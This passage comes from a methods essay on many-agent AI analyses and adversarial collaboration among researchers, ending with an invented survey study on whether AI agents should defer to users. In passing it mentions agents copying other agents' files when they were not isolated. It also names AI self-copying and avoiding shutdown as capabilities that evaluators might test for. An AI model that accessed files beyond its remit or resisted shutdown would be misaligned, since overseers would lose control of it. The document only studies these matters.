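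Other experiments confirm that agents can all overlook the same approach. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six claims about trading in a large American stock fund. All 150 estimated a trend over time in the same way. In an earlier project on similar claims, 58% of human teams measured relative changes instead, which none of the agents did. The wording of the task may have steered the agents towards a trend, but a Bootstrap based on these agents would still have left out the most common human approach.

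Different models tended to choose different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of agents running Sonnet chose one type of statistic, and every agent running Opus chose another. Mixing models therefore adds variety to the analyses. Gao and Xiao later had models from two companies list and check the reasonable choices for ten published studies. For one study, the second model left out an adjustment that the first had treated as essential. With the second model's list, 46% of analyses supported the published conclusion, compared with 10% with the first model's list.

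Having agents read one another's work did not solve the problem. Written AI reviews left the spread of results almost unchanged. When agents saw the five top-rated reports, many copied the reports' methods. On one question, 87% of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. In trial runs without proper isolation, agents found and copied other agents' files. Agents, like human teams, therefore need to work separately.

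Researchers can also miss choices that the agents did make. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) built a tool that finds decisions in the analysts' code instead of starting from a fixed list. They applied it to 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones of the data on referees and red cards. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report. Of the most common decision points, 60% were missing from the list Bertran and colleagues had drawn up for the same data.

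The tool also relies on AI judgement. When run repeatedly on identical input, it grouped the decisions into about 281 to 317 decision points, although the common ones were stable. A person should check its map of the choices against the code for this reason.

### Adapting the method to interviews

In these experiments, agents chose among columns of numbers. With interviews, they would also have to decide what people meant, so a specification would need to include a codebook, a set of codes and a counting rule. Each new codebook means reading every interview again. To limit the rereading, each agent could write ten codebooks and apply ten counting rules to each, for 100 specifications per agent. With 200 interviews and 40 agents, that makes 80,000 readings. People would need 40,000 hours to do this at half an hour per reading.

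The log should contain every version of the codebook and every code with the passage it is based on, but this wouldn't fully explain how an agent interpreted a passage. *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, a 2026 study of health service interviews, found that a model and a human researcher could select the same quotes but summarise them differently, with the model often overgeneralising. Reviewers therefore have a reason to compare each summary with the original words, even when the quotes are well chosen.

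Organisers should assign hopes and expectations separately. Miao and colleagues' immigration prompts combined a political position with a belief about the evidence, so their experiment can't show which of the two mattered. In a value study, organisers could randomly split the agents into four equal groups, one for each combination of expecting a high or low share and hoping for a high or low one. Assigning such roles may not improve the coding. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) reports that personas affected agreement among coding agents without making them much more accurate.

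Agents without an assigned view can have expectations too. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) measured agents' existing beliefs and then gave them the same election data, labelled as coming from the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country. The label changed how some agents worked. Organisers should therefore ask every agent for a prediction before it sees the interviews, as they would with a human team.

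Models can also summarise interviews with some groups less faithfully than others. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) compared life-story interviews with summaries by three small open models. It concluded that these models were poorly suited to comparing experiences across racial backgrounds or analysing men's emotional experiences. The researchers suggest publishing a "positionality portrait" of a model, which shows how its summaries change the content. They ran the models on their own computers to protect participants' privacy. A developer with sensitive interviews may have to do the same, which would limit its choice of models.

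Interviews need a different test from the one with shuffled data, because shuffling their words would destroy their meaning. If the study compares groups, the organisers can shuffle the group labels, as in blind analysis. Any gap between the results of agents with opposing hopes would then come from how they search and select. If the study estimates a single percentage, the organisers can plant answers whose writers have said what they meant.

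Suppose 30% of the people who wrote the planted answers say they want an AI agent to ask before it sends an email. Agents told to hope for a high share report 38% on average, and agents told to hope for a low share report 31%. The assigned hopes account for the 7-point gap. But the two groups average 34.5%, which is 4.5 points too high, so the agents also tend to overcount this wish regardless of which hope they were assigned.

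## Designing the study with researchers who disagree

Researchers who have defended a view in print for years have something to lose if it is wrong, unlike an AI agent told to hope for a result. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who have defended opposing views design one study together and agree on the test before they see its result. Many-analysts studies compare teams only after somebody has written the questions and collected the answers. Adversarial collaborators argue about the questions first, so in value elicitation they might catch a slanted interview guide as well as a slanted reading of the transcripts.

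Other safeguards don't require anyone to disagree. In *Teams of Rivals* (American Scientist, 2025), the psychologist Stephen Ceci and three colleagues argue that a like-minded team can preregister its plan and still have no one who would propose a different measure or try to disprove the hypothesis.

Most of the usual procedure comes from Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*. They called the method new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledges that Edwin Locke and two researchers who disagreed with each other had already done something similar. With some later additions, the steps are:

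1. Find opponents who expect different results from the same study.
2. Appoint an arbiter whom both sides trust. The arbiter settles disputes about the design, controls the data and may publish with one side if the other pulls out.
3. Have each side summarise the other's view, and revise the summary until the other side accepts it.
4. Design a test together. Each side names a result that would change its mind, at least a little, and says how it would interpret an unwelcome one. The arbiter writes this down so that nobody can misremember it later.
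5. Preregister the design, the predictions and the agreed readings.
6. Leave the data collection and analysis to the arbiter or a neutral team.
7. Let each side propose one more study after seeing the results, because the first will probably be inconclusive.
8. Publish one article with everyone as an author. If the sides still disagree, each adds a comment of its own, so that readers know where everyone stands.

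### Two experiments that favoured their designers

Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about what participants understood by the word "and". In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and most judged that she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In a later version, researchers asked some people how many women like Linda are bank tellers and others how many are "bank tellers and active feminists". The second group gave higher numbers.

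Kahneman thought people were judging by resemblance, since Linda sounds like a feminist. Hertwig thought some of them took the phrase to cover both groups, as in "We invited friends and colleagues", and so gave a higher number without making a mistake. In his earlier test, 30% of the people who saw the phrase asked which meaning applied.

Hertwig proposed a clearer wording, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". He predicted that it would remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data for three experiments. They differed mainly in how many other groups, such as high school teachers, each person also had to estimate. The average estimates, out of 100 women like Linda, were:

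| Experiment | Other groups | "Bank tellers" | With "and" | With "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, designed jointly | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third, proposed by Kahneman | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

With the clearer wording, the effect disappeared in Hertwig's experiment and returned in Kahneman's. If the two had worked separately, each could have published an honest study that supported his own view. Two experiments can't rule out coincidence, but readers of the joint article can at least see both results.

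The collaboration narrowed the dispute. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that people don't always judge by resemblance. Neither gave up his general position. Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments had conclusively ruled out ambiguity as the explanation, while Hertwig thought it was too early to say that ambiguity played no role. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study and found no support for Hertwig's explanation (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021).

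None of the three experiments included a question about how participants had understood "and". Kahneman proposed having participants mark their interpretation on a diagram, but only in his closing comment. Researchers who disagree about what participants meant should ask the participants in the first study.

### Publishing a consensus or a disagreement

Ceci and Wendy Williams had published analyses showing no bias against women in hiring for tenure-track jobs, academic posts that can become permanent. Shulamit Kahn had published analyses showing the opposite, Ceci told PsyPost. The three spent almost five years reviewing the research together. Their 2023 paper, *Exploring gender bias in six key domains of academic science*, concluded that women had an advantage in hiring and did as well as men in American grant funding, journal acceptances and recommendation letters. They found bias against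 women in teaching ratings and salaries.

Kahn put her name to a conclusion about hiring that contradicted some of her earlier work, which suggests that the method changed at least one researcher's mind. It is harder to tell what the three still disagree about. Big Think quotes them as saying they "abandoned irreconcilable points", so the review contains only what all of them could accept.

Their agreement also doesn't show that they asked the right questions. The Association for Psychological Science, which published the review, reports that the salary gap was 3.6% after adjusting for rank, experience, productivity, field and type of institution, compared with the usual figure of 18%. If universities are slower to promote women, adjusting for rank hides part of the resulting pay gap. In a commentary, Alexandra Garr-Schultz and colleagues drew attention to academia's preference for stereotypically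 masculine traits such as self-promotion. Comparing men and women with similar records can't show whether universities should reward those traits.

Supporters of two competing theories of consciousness helped design a test of both without first resolving their disagreement. Integrated information theory links consciousness to a network's ability to influence itself, probably mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information widely, with an important role for the prefrontal cortex at the front. As reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), supporters of both theories and a neutral group agreed in advance on predictions, pass marks and what each result would mean. Neutral teams then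 recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters.

Both theories failed important tests. The first predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, which the teams didn't find. The second predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared, and this was mostly absent. The evidence against the second theory is stronger because the teams had recorded clear prefrontal responses when the same images appeared. Only 12 of the electrodes inside patients' brains were in the early visual areas that mattered for the first theory.

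The article gives the neutral group's assessment and each side's own interpretation, but does not name a winner. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper, supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data. The method kept both sides from choosing the analysis that suited them, but there is little sign that it changed their minds. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could respond by keeping their theory's mathematical core and changing which brain areas it applies to.

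### Opponents who understood each other

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a long debate would bring people closer to agreement on the dangers of AI. Its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes 11 sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records, and 11 people who were more concerned, all experts in the field. They read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

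The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by a fifth, but many participants said the arguments weren't what had changed their forecasts. No comparison group spent the same eight weeks without debating, so it is unclear how much the forecasts would have changed anyway.

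According to the institute, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. But a reader's comment on the institute's announcement points out that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Letting each side approve the other's summary of its arguments would probably have caught this.

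The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their views. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. The groups were much closer on the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The project clarified the dispute, including each side's starting assumptions, but resolved little of it. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of how often the arrival of a more intelligent species has led to the extinction of others.

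Researchers who disagree can also make the same mistake. Before this project, the institute had run a larger forecasting tournament with experts and experienced forecasters. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a 2025 follow-up found both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The forecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI systems then achieved.

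Researchers may change their minds more easily when an experiment can answer the question soon. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, took up a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The question was whether they do so even more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. Language models organised the two sides' claims and suggested experiments, which the researchers then refined. In two preregistered experiments, people overestimated more when the faces belonged to such a minority, and the two sides' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

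### What participants think of the method

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 projects. Twenty-nine of them, from 13 projects, completed a survey or gave an interview. Most said the work was harder than an ordinary collaboration, partly because the two sides had to discuss definitions and methods at length. Most also thought the result was better than their other research, and nobody thought it was worse. Serious conflict was rare. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, although nine of them would be choosy about the partner or the question.

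When Isch and colleagues asked whether either side had changed its views, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said that the results had favoured the other side. Five people complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough. Unless every project ended in a draw, the evidence should have gone against some people. Either those people didn't reply, or they interpreted the results in their own favour even after agreeing on the test.

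The people who replied may also have liked the method more than the others did. None of them came from a project that had collapsed. If only half of the 58 people who didn't take part would do it again, the share among all 87 would be 64% rather than 93%. Isch and colleagues found most of the projects through their publications, so even the 87 include few people whose collaborations collapsed early. Clark is also one of the four researchers who argued for the method in *Teams of Rivals*, and the article doesn't mention a sceptical second coder checking how the team sorted the answers.

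Three arbiters gave the most direct testimony about bias. They could see which choices each side would have made alone, and they thought those choices could have led to confident but contradictory results. Designing the study together should prevent this, but three people's impressions don't show how often it does.

### No controlled comparison

Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing adversarial collaborations with ordinary studies. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues say they didn't make this comparison. Existing collaborations can't replace such an experiment, because researchers who agree to work with an opponent may be more open-minded than those who refuse.

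Replication Index's January 2026 blog post *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* describes an argument rather than an adversarial collaboration, so it doesn't fill the gap. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack and the biostatistician Erik van Zwet hadn't designed a study together. They had argued in the comments on another blog about a statistical method that Schimmack had helped develop. Schimmack asked ChatGPT to referee, and it wrote a football-style report in which he won 5–4.

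Schimmack argues that AI is useful as a referee because it has no stake in who wins. But he asked for the report himself, and ChatGPT addressed him as "you" and advised him not to reply again. The report also counted two own goals by Schimmack and three by van Zwet, which under football rules would have made the score 8–6. A fairer test would remove both names and have several models judge the exchange, using instructions both men had approved.

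Value elicitation would suit an experiment on whether pairing researchers who disagree reduces error, because coding a set of short answers takes days rather than years. Organisers could give the same planted answers, whose writers have said what they meant, to 20 pairs of researchers with opposing expectations and 20 like-minded pairs. They would then compare how far the two groups' results were from the truth. If the size of each pair's error has a standard deviation of 4 points, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 2.5 points.

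### Disputes about what people ought to value

The main objection to using the method here is that it suits disputes about facts. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* (2026) warns that it will probably work less well when people disagree about what to value or what counts as evidence. Philip Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell, quoted in the Wikipedia article *Adversarial collaboration*, call it "most feasible when least needed". It is easiest for camps that already have testable theories and accept the same standards for testing them.

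Some disagreements among researchers who study what people want from AI are moral, and others may be about evidence. For example, a researcher who shares Braun and Clarke's view of coding has little reason to accept a test based on how many people were assigned a certain code. *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)* (Mayo, 2025) describes a similar problem in statistics, where rival camps talk past each other because they disagree about what makes a good test.

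Heterodox Academy's reply is that opponents may still be able to find factual claims within a moral dispute and test those. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about AI risk, sorts the premises of that debate into definitions, facts, causes and morals. The same can be done for the question of whether an AI agent should obey an instruction it considers a mistake:

| Type of question | Example | What could answer it |
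|---|---|---|
| Definition | Does "warn me, then do it" count as obeying? | An agreement between the researchers |
| Fact | What did participants mean by "make me wait"? | Asking them |
| Cause | Do people lose more money if agents always obey? | An experiment |
| Moral | Should people be free to make costly mistakes? | Moral argument, which data can inform but not replace |

The reply works fairly well for value elicitation, because what participants want is a fact, even though it concerns their values. Two researchers can agree on what people said while disagreeing about whether a developer should follow it. But researchers' moral views can still affect how they define their terms. A researcher who thinks people should have the last word will be inclined to count "warn me, then do it" as obedience, while one who wants AI to protect people may stress the warning. Most of the disagreement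 may also remain after the facts are settled, as the forecasters expected it would after their best question about AI risk was answered.

### Deference or independence

In an invented study, Ruth and Sam disagree about what people want an AI agent to do when it thinks the user is making a mistake. Ruth expects people to want deference, meaning that the agent does what the user says, and predicts that 65% will choose it. Sam expects them to want independence, meaning that the agent acts on its own judgement, and predicts that only 35% will choose deference.

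They start by summarising each other's views. Ruth writes that Sam thinks "people want to be overruled". He rejects this, but accepts "people want an agent to refuse when it has good reason to think they will get hurt". Sam writes that Ruth thinks "people want a servant", and she changes it to "people want the last word in their own affairs". Both views allow the agent to warn the user, but Ruth and Sam disagree about what it should do if the user insists.

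For the guide, Ruth would have asked, "How would you feel if an AI refused to do what you told it?" Sam would have asked, "Should an AI help you do something it knows will hurt you?" Each objects to the other's wording, so they settle on "The agent tells you it thinks this is a mistake. You still want to go ahead. What should it do?"

They also disagree about the example, so each picks one. Ruth chooses booking a flight with a very short connection, and Sam chooses sending savings to someone who may be a fraudster. They randomly assign 300 people to each example.

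In the codebook, "go ahead" counts as deference and "refuse" as independence. Ruth and Sam disagree about answers such as "make me wait a day". Ruth says the user still gets her way, while Sam says the agent has overruled her for a day. The arbiter gives these answers their own code and adds a question for anyone who mentions a delay: "If you still insist the next day, should the agent do it?" A "yes" counts as deference.

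**The readings.** Before collecting any data, they agree on what each result would mean. As in the diet study, "most" means that the whole 95% interval is above 50%, and "fewer than half" that it is all below:

| Flight | Savings | Agreed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Most | Most | People generally want deference, and Sam changes his view |
| Fewer than half | Fewer than half | People generally don't want deference, and Ruth changes her view |
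| Most | Fewer than half | It depends on what is at stake, and both narrow their claims |
| Fewer than half | Most | Neither expected this, so they check the coding first |
| Interval includes 50% in either case | | People are divided in that case, and neither side claims it as support |

For the flight, 213 of 300 people (71%, interval 66% to 76%) want the agent to go ahead. For the savings, 117 say it should go ahead, 120 say it should refuse, 45 want a delay and 18 are unclear. Of the 45, 36 say the agent should do it if they still insist the next day. Adding these to the 117 gives 153 for deference (51%, interval 45% to 57%). Ruth and Sam therefore have to report that most people want deference about the flight and that people are divided about the savings.

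Working alone, Ruth might have asked only about the flight and reported 71%, close to her own prediction. Sam might have asked only about the savings, counted every delay as independence and reported 39%, which was close to Sam's prediction.

The answers to the follow-up question also show what the 45 people meant, but not what the agent should do with the savings. Ruth writes that people are free to risk their own money. Sam writes that the agent should refuse because a victim of fraud can't get the money back. The developer has to choose between these positions, but it now knows that neither has clear majority support.

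### What neither researcher questions

Ruth and Sam check the assumptions they disagree about, but they both assume that people who say "go ahead" want the last word. Suppose that 60 of the 153 people who chose deference about their savings did so only because they don't trust an AI system to recognise fraud, and would want it to refuse if it were almost always right. Then only 93 of the 300, or 31%, want the last word for its own sake. A rule that the agent must always obey would suit the other 60 only until agents became reliable enough. Ruth and Sam would miss this because they both see the question as a choice between freedom and protection, and neither thinks to ask how much people trust the agent's judgement.

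Both sides also assume that only the user's wishes matter, although the savings may belong to a couple. They treat deference and independence as two ends of one scale, so the codebook has no category for someone who wants the agent to call the bank and let a person decide. They also both use hypothetical cases, in which insisting has no consequences. An arbiter from the same field may well share all these assumptions.

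A second pair of opponents might question some of them, especially if one investigates fraud for a bank or refuses to use AI agents. Ruth and Sam can also ask people in a pilot study what the question leaves out. After the main study, they should reread the 18 answers they coded as "unclear", since some may make a clear point that the codebook didn't cover.
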